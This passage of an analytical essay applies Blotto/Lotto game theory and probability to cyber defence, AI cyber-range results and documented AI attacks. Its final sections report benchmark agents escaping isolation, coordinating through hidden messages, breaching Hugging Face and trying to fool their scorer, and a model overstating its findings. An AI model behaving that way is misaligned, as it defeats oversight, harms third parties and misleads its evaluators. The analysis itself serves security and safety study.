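Copies with a common goal could also waste effort. If ten copies each picked one of ten targets at random, they would cover only six or seven targets on average. If they all reasoned identically from the same information, they might all pick the same one. A shared list of assignments would prevent this, but the copies would need to communicate or to have received different instructions at the start.

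If copies of an attacker did coordinate, single-attacker models would describe them better than team models. In the fixed-budget example, a defender with $10 million has a 0.75 probability of holding all five targets against one attacker with $1 million. A team of ten such attackers is no more dangerous if nine of them free ride. Ten cooperating copies with $1 million each would reduce the defender's probability to 0.10, but if they had to share the original $1 million, it would stay at 0.75.

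## When damage adds up across targets

A thief who robs bank accounts gains from every further breach, unlike a spy after a single secret. When damage adds up in this way, the defender wants to keep as much of the total value as it can, and losing one target out of a hundred is a small setback.

### Colonel Blotto and General Lotto

The standard model of such a contest is the Colonel Blotto game. Two sides with fixed budgets simultaneously divide their money among *n* targets. The winner-take-all rule applies to each target, and each side's payoff is the total value of the targets it wins. Unspent money is worth nothing. The mathematician Émile Borel described the first version in 1921, and Paarporn and Marden trace the colonel's name to a 1950 research memorandum for the US Air Force.

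As in the one-breach game, either side is at a disadvantage if the other can predict its allocation. Suppose a defender with 9 units puts 3 on each of three equally valuable targets. An attacker with 7 units can put 3.5 on each of the first two and win both. A defender who expects this can switch to 4, 4 and 1 and hold all three. But an attacker who expects the switch can put 4.5 on the first target and 2.5 on the third, and again win two.

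Both sides therefore randomize, but exact solutions are hard to find because the random amounts must add up to the budget every time. The General Lotto game removes this difficulty by requiring each side to meet its budget only on average, as in the fixed-budget game where a single breach was enough. Hart (2008) introduced the name in *Discrete Colonel Blotto and General Lotto Games* and solved a version in which spending comes in whole units.

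If the defender's budget is *X* and the attacker's is *Y*, the defender expects to keep a share of the total value equal to

1 − *Y* ÷ (2*X*) if *X* is at least *Y*, and

*X* ÷ (2*Y*) if it is smaller.

The number of targets does not appear in either formula. The equilibrium strategies in *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2015) show why. Suppose the defender has the larger budget and a target holds a fraction *v* of the total value. The defender spends a random amount on that target between 0 and 2*vX*, with every amount equally likely, so the average is *vX*. The attacker ignores the target with probability 1 − *Y*/*X* and otherwise draws an amount from the same range.

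An attacker who spends *y* on this target wins it with probability *y* ÷ (2*vX*). Since the target is worth *v*, the expected gain is *y* ÷ (2*X*), which doesn't depend on *v*. Each dollar therefore earns the attacker the same expected return at every target, and its whole budget *Y* earns *Y* ÷ (2*X*) however many targets there are. When the attacker has the larger budget, the roles reverse, and the defender leaves some targets unprotected.

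### The same budgets under two rules

The defender again has $10 million and the attacker has $1 million. The last column of the table repeats the results for a defender who must hold every target.

| Targets | Additive damage: share of value kept | Additive damage: expected breaches | One breach is enough: chance of holding all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.05 | 95% |
| 10 | 95% | 0.5 | 50% |
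| 20 | 95% | 1 | 25% |
| 100 | 95% | 5 | 5% |

Under additive damage, 95% is the average share of the value that survives, so with a hundred targets about five are lost. The last column instead gives the chance of losing no targets.

With up to ten targets, the attackers in the two games can behave the same way at each target. With ten targets, each one faces a 10% chance of an attack in both games, and half the attacks succeed. The spy attacks at most one target at a time, whereas the thief doesn't care whether he attacks targets together or separately, because only the total damage matters.

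The comparison keeps the total value and both budgets fixed, so each target is worth less when there are more of them. If each new target instead adds $1 million of value, going from ten targets to a hundred raises the expected loss from $0.5 million to $5 million. The defender still keeps 95% of the value, because both sides' spending per target falls to a tenth. But the larger total would probably attract a better-funded attacker. If the attacker's budget also grew tenfold, to $10 million, the defender would keep only half the value.

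The comparison also assumes the winner-take-all rule. Under the lottery rule, both sides divide their budgets equally among equally valuable targets, according to *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games* (Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2011). The defender then holds each target with probability 10/11, so it keeps about 91% of the value, again for any number of targets.

Strict budgets again favor the stronger side when there are few targets. Kovenock and Roberson show that the weaker side wins nothing if its budget is less than 1/*n* of the stronger side's, which happens here when there are fewer than ten targets. With twenty or more targets, strict and average budgets give the same 95%.

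Finally, both sides must value the targets alike. A stolen patient record may be worth a few dollars to a thief and far more to the hospital. When values differ, Kovenock and Roberson find that the game can have several equilibria with different payoffs. In their example, the two sides have equal budgets but value 90% of the targets differently. One side values half of those targets nine times as much as the other does, and the reverse is true for the rest. In one equilibrium, each side gets 82% of what it values. In another, one side gets 93% and the other 54%. The model alone can't predict which equilibrium will occur.

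### How the defender should spend

When damage adds up across targets, the next dollar of security spending should go where it prevents the largest expected loss. Suppose a company has two separate stores of customer funds and can afford to upgrade the security of one. The larger store holds $10 million and has a 4% chance of a breach, which the upgrade would cut to 3%. The smaller holds $500,000 and has a 20% chance, which the upgrade would cut to 10%. Upgrading the larger store would prevent an expected loss of $100,000, compared with $50,000 for the smaller one.

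The answer changes if the two stores contain the same secret instead of money. If breaches are independent, upgrading the larger store raises the chance of keeping the secret from 76.8% to 77.6%, while upgrading the smaller one raises it to 86.4%. The company should now protect the store an intruder is most likely to breach, whatever else it contains.

These calculations assume that the attacker doesn't respond to the upgrade. In the General Lotto game, where the attacker does respond, the defender's average spending on each target is proportional to the target's value. If three targets are worth $50 million, $30 million and $20 million, a defender with a budget of $10 million spends an average of $5 million, $3 million and $2 million on them. A defender whose targets all contain the same secret would spend an equal amount on each.

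The defender should also hide what it spends. If an attacker could see $1 million on each of ten equal targets, it could spend just over that amount on one of them and take 10% of the total value. Hidden, random spending reduces the expected loss to 5%. Kovenock and Roberson describe a model by Powell in which the defender moves first and knows more than the attacker about which targets are vulnerable. The defender wants to protect its most vulnerable targets, but doing so may show the attacker which ones they are.

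A defender facing additive damage should usually accept some breaches. Suppose the targets are worth $100 million in total, and raising the defender's budget from $10 million to $20 million reduces the expected loss from $5 million to $2.5 million. The extra $10 million saves only $2.5 million, so it isn't worth spending. If the targets are instead ten copies of one secret worth $100 million, the same increase raises the chance of keeping the secret from 50% to 75%, which is worth $25 million.

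If the attacker's budget *Y* stays at $1 million and total value is *V*, a defender facing additive damage minimizes the sum of spending and expected loss by spending *X* = √(*VY* ÷ 2), or about $7.1 million here. The defender should expect to lose another $7.1 million to breaches. With *n* copies of the secret, the best budget is √(*nVY* ÷ 2), or about $22.4 million for ten copies.

### Recovery and smaller losses

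When damage adds up across targets, recovery substitutes for protection. If a bank can recover half of whatever thieves take from any target, its expected loss falls from 5% of the total to 2.5%. Doubling the security budget would achieve the same reduction for another $10 million, so recovery is worth buying if it costs less than that and the money would otherwise go to protection. If recovery works better at some targets than at others, the bank should move protection toward the targets where losses are hardest to recover.

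Recovery helps much less when the first breach is irreversible, such as the theft of a secret. A company with ten copies of a secret has a 50% chance of keeping it, however good its repairs are. Deleting five copies would raise that chance to 75%. Fast detection helps only if it comes before the harm is complete, for example if the files take a week to copy and the company notices on the second day.

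Dividing value among more targets is another way to limit the loss from a breach. In the General Lotto game, this doesn't change the expected loss, but it can make disasters rarer. With everything in one place, the defender has a 5% chance of losing it all. With the same value spread over a hundred targets that fail independently, the defender still loses about 5% on average, but almost never more than a fifth. The benefit disappears if the attacker can breach all hundred at once.

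### Students play Colonel Blotto

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the theory on 128 undergraduates at Purdue University. In each round, a student with 200 tokens and a student with 120 each divided their tokens among eight boxes. All the boxes had the same value, and unspent tokens were worth nothing. Everyone played 15 rounds under the winner-take-all rule and 15 under the lottery rule. Half the students changed partners at random between rounds, and half kept the same partner.

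The students had strict budgets, but with eight boxes and this ratio of budgets, the theory predicts the same results whether budgets are strict or only have to hold on average. Under winner-take-all, the weaker player should leave any given box empty 40% of the time and otherwise put between 0 and 50 tokens in it. The stronger player should put a random amount in every box. Under the lottery rule, the weaker player should put 15 tokens in every box and the stronger player 25.

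| Rule | Stronger player's share of boxes (predicted, actual) | Weaker player's share of boxes (predicted, actual) |
|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 70%, 71% | 30%, 29% |
| Lottery | 63%, 64% | 37%, 36% |

Under winner-take-all, the students' overall spending pattern was also close to the prediction. Only 0.5% of allocations exceeded 50 tokens, and the weaker players often left boxes empty. In theory, they should still compete for nearly five of the eight boxes on average. In the weakest-link experiment by Kovenock and colleagues, where attackers needed only one win, most attackers under the same rule struck only one target.

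Under the lottery rule, the agreement on payoffs is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems. Only about 45% of the stronger players' allocations and 35% of the weaker players' were at the predicted levels, but even large departures from an equal split reduce payoffs only slightly on average if they are not too extreme. Students also had no reason to save tokens, so they couldn't overspend as they had in the weakest-link experiment.

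Individual students were more predictable than is optimal in theory. Under winner-take-all with changing partners, the stronger players repeated the previous round's number of tokens in a box 52% of the time. They were also more likely to repeat an amount that had just won. With a fixed partner, who could notice and exploit such habits, the repeat rate fell to about 18% for stronger players and from 36% to 24% for weaker ones. A security team that sees a different attacker each time may slip into the same habit, which attackers could exploit if they share what they learn.

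### When losses stop adding up

Damage adds up across targets only if the harm from each breach is the same whatever happens elsewhere. This assumption is reasonable for a few thefts from unrelated accounts, but less plausible when targets depend on one another or many fail at once.

Some targets are useful only in combination. *The Defense of Networked Targets in General Lotto games* (Aghajan, Paarporn and Marden, 2023) studies a network in which the value lies in the links between targets, and a link works only if the defender holds both ends. If three targets are in a line, a defender who loses only the middle one still holds two thirds of the targets but has no working links.

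If a network's targets divide into two groups, with links only between the groups, the defender keeps 1 − *Y*/*X* of the links when *X* is at least 2*Y*. A defender with $10 million facing an attacker with $1 million therefore keeps 90% of the links instead of 95%. Aghajan and colleagues find the same result for a line, a star and a ring with an even number of targets, and show that no other network is harder to defend. The defender should spend on each target in proportion to its number of links.

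The attacker's advantage is the same as if its budget had doubled, because protecting a link means protecting two targets, while breaking it takes only one breach. The reasoning extends to larger groups. Suppose the targets form separate groups of *m*, and a group is worth something only while all its members hold. The defender then keeps

1 − *mY* ÷ (2*X*)

of the value on average, provided *X* is at least *mY*. With groups of five, the defender in the example keeps 75%, and with groups of ten it keeps 50%. If all the targets belong to one group, this is the formula for a single sufficient breach. Additive damage and the one-breach case are therefore the two ends of a range, and dependence between targets moves a system from one toward the other.

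Repair capacity can also run out. Suppose an electricity company has four repair crews, each crew can restore one substation a day, and each broken substation costs $1 million for every day or part of a day that it is out of service. Up to four breaches on one day cost $1 million each. If there are eight, four of the substations wait until the second day, and the total cost is $12 million. Twenty breaches on one day cost $60 million, three times as much as they would on separate days.

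If customers' backup generators have fuel for only two days, the ninth breach does much more damage than the eighth, because its repair runs into a third day. The system has a threshold at nine breaches. An attacker also has a reason to wait until it can strike many substations at once, which it would not have if damage were additive.

Financial losses can have a threshold too. Suppose a company has $100 million spread equally over a hundred accounts and goes bankrupt if it loses more than $10 million. If each account has an independent 5% chance of being emptied, the company's expected loss is $5 million, and the chance that it loses eleven or more accounts and goes bankrupt is about 1%.

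Now suppose the attacker does nothing 90% of the time and attacks every account the other 10% of the time, spending the same random amount on each. The defender still draws a separate random amount for every account. As with a software flaw shared by every target, the expected loss stays the same but the breaches happen together, which raises the chance of bankruptcy to about 9%.

Spending in proportion to each target's value is no longer a safe rule once there is a threshold. *Majoritarian Blotto contests with asymmetric battlefields* examines contests with one large target and several smaller ones, in which a player must win a majority of the total value. In equilibrium, players on average spend more than a proportional share of their budget on the large target. Laboratory subjects also did this when the difference in value was greatest. A defender near a threshold should identify the targets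 whose loss could push the total past it, and spend more on them than their separate values would justify.

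## The claim that an attacker needs to succeed only once

A common saying in computer security is that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender must succeed every time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, repeats it in arguing that AI may favor offense. The models of a single sufficient breach were less gloomy, since a defender with a large enough budget could often hold every target. The saying is more pessimistic because it rests on four premises about how attacks work:

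1. There are many ways in.
2. Any one of them gives the attacker what it wants.
3. Failed attempts cost little, and the attacker can keep trying.
4. The defender cannot stop an attack that is under way.

If all four hold, the defender's only hope is to close every way in before an attacker finds it.

### Anderson's bug count

Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) contains the classic calculation behind the claim. Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, supposes that a large product such as Windows 2000 has a million bugs, and that each turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. Testing would then turn up one bug every 1,000 hours on average.

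Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into the British Army's computer, whose software has a million bugs. He tests the software for 1,000 hours a year and finds one bug. Brian, whose job is to stop him, has far more help and finds 100,000 in the same year. But that is only a tenth of the total, so the chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug is 10%.

The calculation assumes that all bugs are equally hard to find. Suppose the product also has 1,000 easier bugs, each of which turns up once in a million hours of testing. Paddy would find one of those a year too. But Brian needs about 100 million hours to find his 100,000 hard bugs, and in that time he would find each easy one about a hundred times. The easy bug that Paddy finds is therefore almost useless to him, provided Brian gets it fixed. The side that searches more does better as the two sides' searches become more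 alike.

An attacker with many ways in also may not be able to try them all. In *C2*, a post to a security mailing list, Guido (2014) objects that attackers have limited resources and must choose the methods that work in the most situations. A defender who knows these methods can concentrate on them. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that this limit may be disappearing. Traditional defenses assume that attackers lack the resources to push through several layers of protection at every target, but AI agents could make this feasible.

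Shared patches reduce the number of ways in for everyone who installs them. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), one AI system in a competition run by the US defense research agency DARPA found 77% of the flaws planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%. If patches close 61% of flaws at random, an attacker who knows of one flaw has a 39% chance of being able to use it. An attacker who knows of ten has a 99% chance of being able to use at least one. Partial patching is therefore a much weaker defense against attackers who find many flaws than against those who find few.

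### An intrusion is a chain

A flaw in one program rarely gives an attacker everything they want. An intruder who gets into a receptionist's computer may still have to find the server that holds the secret, steal a password for it and copy the files out. Each step has to work, so the intrusion is a series system from the attacker's side.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has built a simulated attack called "The Last Ones" that shows what this means in practice. The target is a corporate network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

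In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3.

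If every step had the same independent chance *s* of success, a model would finish all 32 steps with probability *s*³². A completion rate of 30% implies that *s* is 0.3^(1/32), or 96.3%, and a rate of 60% implies 98.4%. A gain of about two percentage points per step therefore doubles the completion rate, and it has a proportionally larger effect in longer attacks.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 32 steps | 100 steps |
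|---|---|---|---|
| 96.3% | 69% | 30% | 2% |
| 98.4% | 85% | 60% | 20% |

A long chain of steps therefore protects well against an attacker who makes occasional mistakes, but that protection can disappear quickly as the attacker improves. In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report still held that AI systems could not reliably carry out long attack sequences without humans (TechInformed, *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans*), but Mythos Preview finished the range two months later.

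The per-step figures are only illustrative. With ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could easily be luck, since 3 in 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. The steps also don't seem to be equally hard. If they were, the seven unfinished April attempts would have stopped after about 12 steps on average, but AISI's figures imply that they reached about 18. This suggests that a few difficult steps late in the attack stopped most of them. A defender would gain more from adding one such obstacle than from adding several easy ones.

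An attacker can also have several ways past each obstacle. If it has one method at each of the 32 steps, and each method works 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds less than 0.1% of the time. With two independent methods at every step, each step succeeds 96% of the time and the whole attack 27% of the time. With three, the attack succeeds 77% of the time. The premise that an attacker has "many ways in" is therefore stronger when it applies to every step instead of only the first.

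### Later and harder tests

By July, the best models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, nearly completed the 32-step range on average, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed it in 1 of 10 attempts. Anyone can download and run Kimi K3, but CAISI (2026), the US government's counterpart to AISI, rates it significantly below the leading models.

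The range was an easy target in other respects. Every model started with access to the network, faced no active defenders and wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI's later range, "Zero Energy", has stronger security controls and no planted route to the goal. A model starts without login credentials and has to take control of the research section of a company's network.

AISI published the results in December. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every attempt they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 and 12 out of 12. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity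 test in five hours* adds that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

However, the models skipped the intended first step of breaking into outward-facing machines, because a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services directly. This makes the test weaker evidence that models can cross from one part of a network to another, but it also shows how one configuration error can undo the separation a defender relies on. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and some of Windows's built-in protections, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alerts.

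### What retries are worth

An attack with a 1% chance of success sounds unpromising. But if an attacker makes a hundred independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

The number of attempts an attacker can afford depends on the price of each one. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a success costs *c* ÷ *p* on average. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full-length run on The Last Ones at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a downloadable Chinese model. If both succeeded 1% of the time, a success would cost about $8,500 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $119 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far through the attack, so its success rate may be lower.

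Separating parts of a network means an attacker needs more attempts to succeed. If an internal barrier stops 95% of the intruders who reach it, the chance of success per attempt falls from 1% to 0.05%. The chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is then about 5%. An attacker needs 2,000 attempts to get back to 63%, which is a serious obstacle for a human team and a smaller one for software that costs a dollar a run.

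Whether repeated attempts are independent matters more than their price. Suppose a model can always breach one network in a hundred and can never breach the others. Its success rate on a network chosen at random is 1%, but if it fails once at a particular network, it will fail there every time. The Zero Energy results look more like this than like independent attempts, because each model either always succeeded or always failed, so retrying the same attack would probably not have helped GPT-5.6 Sol.

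In this case, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts on different networks succeeds can still be 63%. Persistence therefore helps a criminal who will rob anyone more than it helps a spy who wants one company's secret.

Retries can also have better odds than independent attempts, because they can build on earlier progress. In tests reported in RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one model saved time and money by building on a different model's progress in the same system. If a defender stops an intrusion but leaves a stolen password working, the next attempt starts further along.

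The premise that failure costs little is weakest when a failed attempt can alert the defender. Let *q* be the chance that a failure leads the defender to find the attacker's route and close it for good. Each attempt then ends in success with probability *p*, in a permanent shutout with probability (1 − *p*)·*q*, or in neither. An attacker who keeps trying until one of the first two happens succeeds with probability

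*p* ÷ [*p* + (1 − *p*)·*q*].

| Chance that a failure leads to a shutout | Eventual success if each attempt works 1% of the time | Eventual success if each attempt works 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 9% | 81% |
| 50% | 2% | 46% |

Even a small chance of a shutout ruins the strategy of making many poor attempts, but it does little to stop an attacker who usually succeeds within a few tries. Blocking one internet address isn't a shutout if the attacker can come back from another and use the same flaw.

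### The intruder's dilemma

Richard Bejtlich, a security specialist, reverses the claim in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009), a post on his TaoSecurity blog. He calls the usual claim the defender's dilemma. The intruder's dilemma is that the defender needs to detect only one sign of the intruder's presence to start responding. He adds that somebody is more likely to notice an intrusion as it spreads to more systems.

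The intruder's dilemma is severe in the 32-step attack. Suppose the defender has an independent chance at each step of noticing the intruder and throwing it out. The table shows how often three attackers would then finish, given how often each would finish with nobody watching.

| Chance of detection per step | Attacker who would finish 30% of the time | 60% of the time | Every time |
|---|---|---|---|
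| 0 | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| 2% | 16% | 31% | 52% |
| 5% | 6% | 12% | 19% |
| 10% | 1% | 2% | 3% |

If an attack takes about 30 steps and the defender has a 5% chance of catching the attacker at each one, the attacker will fail about four times out of five, even without making a technical mistake. To succeed more often, the attacker has to take fewer steps or become harder to detect.

Recent models seem to have improved less at evading detection than at breaking in. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on separate skills. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% both on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws, up from Sol's 94% and 85%. On evading detection, it scored 52%, compared with Sol's 51%. The evaluation found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

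Very few published tests include an active defender. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.6 as the defender of two simulated networks. On one network, which the attacker had taken over when it was undefended, the agent detected the attack in 32 minutes, contained it in 48 and lost no machines. On the other, it delayed the compromise from about 4 hours to 12 and reduced the number of machines lost from 11 to 6.

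A weaker model defending the second network made no difference. It left stolen passwords valid, didn't change the monitoring settings and locked itself out. Detection is therefore worth little unless the defender also responds competently. Some blocked attackers began attacking the software running the simulation, so closing one route may push an attacker toward routes the defender hasn't considered.

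The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes another test on a defended network, run by the consulting firm Booz Allen. Claude Mythos was the only model tested that went all the way from first access to full administrative control. The network had intrusion-detection sensors, and Booz Allen used their records in scoring the models. Recording an attack doesn't by itself stop it, so this result doesn't show that Mythos could beat a team that acts on those records.

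The best reply to Bejtlich is that detection may come too late. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns of "flash attacks" that finish before human defenders can respond. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes. An alert team would have time to interrupt an attack of that length, but the attack could also start and finish overnight.

Bejtlich concedes in TaoSecurity's *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009) that intruders are harder to detect if they stay briefly and take little data, but he considers both conditions good for the defense. This is true against a thief, who steals less in a short visit, but a spy who needs only one password list can succeed completely in that time.

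### Does AI favor the attacker?

AI can make both attack and defense faster and cheaper, so its effect depends on what happens when both sides increase their efforts. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) traces the study of this question in computer security to a 2019 paper by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who argued that when both sides invest more, attackers gain at first and defenders gain later.

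Anderson's numbers produce the same pattern. In the table, Paddy starts with 1,000 hours of testing a year and Brian with 100 million, and AI multiplies both by the same factor. A bug is usable if Paddy has found it and Brian hasn't.

| Testing by both sides | Bugs Paddy finds | Share that Brian has missed | Usable bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 10 times as much | 10 | 37% | 3.7 |
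| 100 times as much | 100 | 0.005% | 0.005 |

At first, Paddy's extra discoveries outweigh Brian's, because most of the bugs are still unknown to both. Once Brian has found nearly all of them, almost any bug Paddy finds is one Brian already knows about. The defender gains this late advantage only if developers fix every bug Brian reports, users install the fixes, and new code doesn't add bugs at the same rate. The International AI Safety Report's 2025 update warns that AI coding assistants can introduce flaws into widely used programs.

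It also matters who gets the better tools first. Paddy has 9 usable bugs if only his testing rises tenfold, and 0.37 if only Brian's does. Defenders with access to the best closed models may therefore have a useful head start, but it is short. In July, AISI estimated that downloadable models trailed the leading closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

Many organizations may not use the head start. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* credits Andrew Lohn (2025) with thoroughly examining how AI benefits attackers and defenders differently, but points out that any advantage for defenders assumes that companies will invest in defense. If a small company running old software waits a year to install its supplier's fix for a flaw, it remains vulnerable for that year. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* calls for industries to work together to patch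 the flaws that the newest models reveal, and then to deploy AI-enabled defenses.

Automation does help defenders who use it. AISI spent two weeks using several models to search a test version of its own research platform for configuration errors. The team found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

Direct contests between AI attackers and AI defenders are scarce and hard to interpret. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) pitted agents against each other in 15-minute hacking competitions. The defenders succeeded 23.9% of the time if they also had to keep their services running, and 15.2% if they had to prevent every intrusion. Neither rate differed significantly from the attackers'. The paper concludes that AI has no clear built-in advantage in attack, but the test may have been too small to detect one. The drop from 23.9% to 15.2% is at least consistent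 with the saying, since preventing every intrusion is harder.

### When the claim holds

The claim is closest to the truth for an attacker looking for flaws. Paddy tests his own copy of Windows, so a failed attempt takes only time and doesn't alert Brian. AI reduces the time he needs, and he can keep searching as long as unfixed bugs remain.

Using the flaw is different, because Paddy must now act on a computer that someone else controls. The claim still holds if he is only a few steps from what he wants and can finish before anyone responds, or if the defender notices his failures but leaves his route open. But if the defender watches every step and can act within minutes, Paddy may need dozens of successes in a row, and the defender may need to succeed only once to stop him.

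Which description fits an organization depends more on its own security than on the attacker's AI model. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the Zero Energy results provided no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees.

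## AI attacks on computer and information systems

For the hospital with three copies of its patient records, theft and permanent loss followed different rules, and repair costs follow a third. Suppose a company keeps a copy of a file on each of ten machines, and an intruder has an independent 5% chance of breaching each machine.

| What the company wants to protect | When harm occurs | Rule for the company | Result |
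|---|---|---|---|
| The file's secrecy | The intruder reads any one copy | Weakest link | 40% chance of a leak |
| The file's survival | The intruder deletes all ten copies | Best shot | 1 in 10 trillion chance of losing the file |
| The machines themselves | Each breach costs the same to repair | Summation | 0.5 breached machines on average |

Each extra copy of the file makes loss less likely but a leak more likely. With one copy, the chance of each is 5%. A second copy cuts the chance of loss to 0.25% but raises the chance of a leak to 9.75%. With three copies, the chance of loss is about 1 in 8,000, so further copies barely reduce it, but each still adds three to five percentage points to the chance of a leak. Unless losing the file would be far worse than leaking it, the company should stop at two or three copies.

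The company could also change the rule by using cryptography to split the file into ten pieces, so that any three rebuild it and any two reveal nothing. With one piece on each machine, an intruder has to breach three machines to read the file and eight to destroy it. The chance of a leak falls from 40% to about 1.2%, and the chance of a loss is still about 1 in 600 million. The drawback is that staff must gather three pieces whenever they need the file.

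### What the attacker wants

An AI system trying to leave a closed test environment needs only one success, as does a spy after a single secret. But the gains from stealing computing power or ordinary records add up, since a second hijacked machine is about as useful as the first and a thousand customer records sell for more than ten do.

The number of attempts matters most when one success is enough to cause the full harm. If a laboratory tests 20,000 AI agents in closed environments and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of getting out, the chance that at least one does is 86%. To bring that down to 1%, the laboratory would have to reduce each agent's chance to about 1 in 2 million. The expected number of escapes is two, which the laboratory might accept if each escape did a small and separate amount of harm.

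Several AI attacks on real organizations have been documented. Most of the 2026 cases began as safety tests that went wrong, so they are not a representative sample of what criminals or governments might do.

### An espionage campaign against thirty organizations

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's Claude model against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

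Within each organization, security followed the weakest-link rule, because the group needed only one route to the valuable files. Across the thirty targets, the value of the intelligence followed the summation rule, because different organizations, such as a chemical company and a government agency, hold different secrets.

Automation matters here mainly because it lets attackers do more in the time they have. In Anthropic's example of finding and exploiting a flaw, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In its example of copying a database, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. If both tasks had taken this long at each of the thirty targets, Claude would have worked for 90 to 300 hours and the operators for 3.5 to 15. The operators probably worked longer than that, because Claude often overstated its findings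 and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, so somebody had to check.

The group also had a weak link, because all thirty operations ran through one AI provider, which could ban the group's accounts once it noticed them. A group running a downloadable model on its own computers would not have this problem.

"A handful" is too vague to calculate a success rate from, since three intrusions would be 10% and six would be 20%. Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, so it may have missed intrusions that the group completed with other tools. Its report also does not give a value for what the group took.

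### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. But they found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

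METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's production machines, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of private data. They went from a single machine to administrative control over several clusters in under 13 hours.

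The number of machines breached, 41, is a poor measure of the harm. Passwords and keys from one machine gave access to others, so the breaches were neither independent nor equally serious. A single valid key could matter more than the next ten machines breached.

The agents' goal was closer to best shot. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. METR found that many of the agents involved had tasks with no solution, so they looked for a general way to fool the automated scorer, and one such trick would have served them all. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on a search for solutions. Either way, they gained nothing. Most already had the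 answer they needed but wrongly believed that the scorer would reject it because of how they had obtained it.

Discoveries also spread the way a patch does. When one agent found 14 working Hugging Face passwords on the public internet, it posted them for the others, so they didn't have to find them again. The work of testing ideas, by contrast, added up across hundreds of agents.

The theory of attacking teams predicts that one member does the work and the rest free ride. Copies of an AI system with a common goal had seemed likely to behave differently, and METR's findings partly support this. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the group. Others took assignments from a coordinating agent, which wrote that there were "too many duplicate efforts". But the agents did not always cooperate. OpenAI quotes one complaining that another had blocked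 its work and ignored requests to pause.

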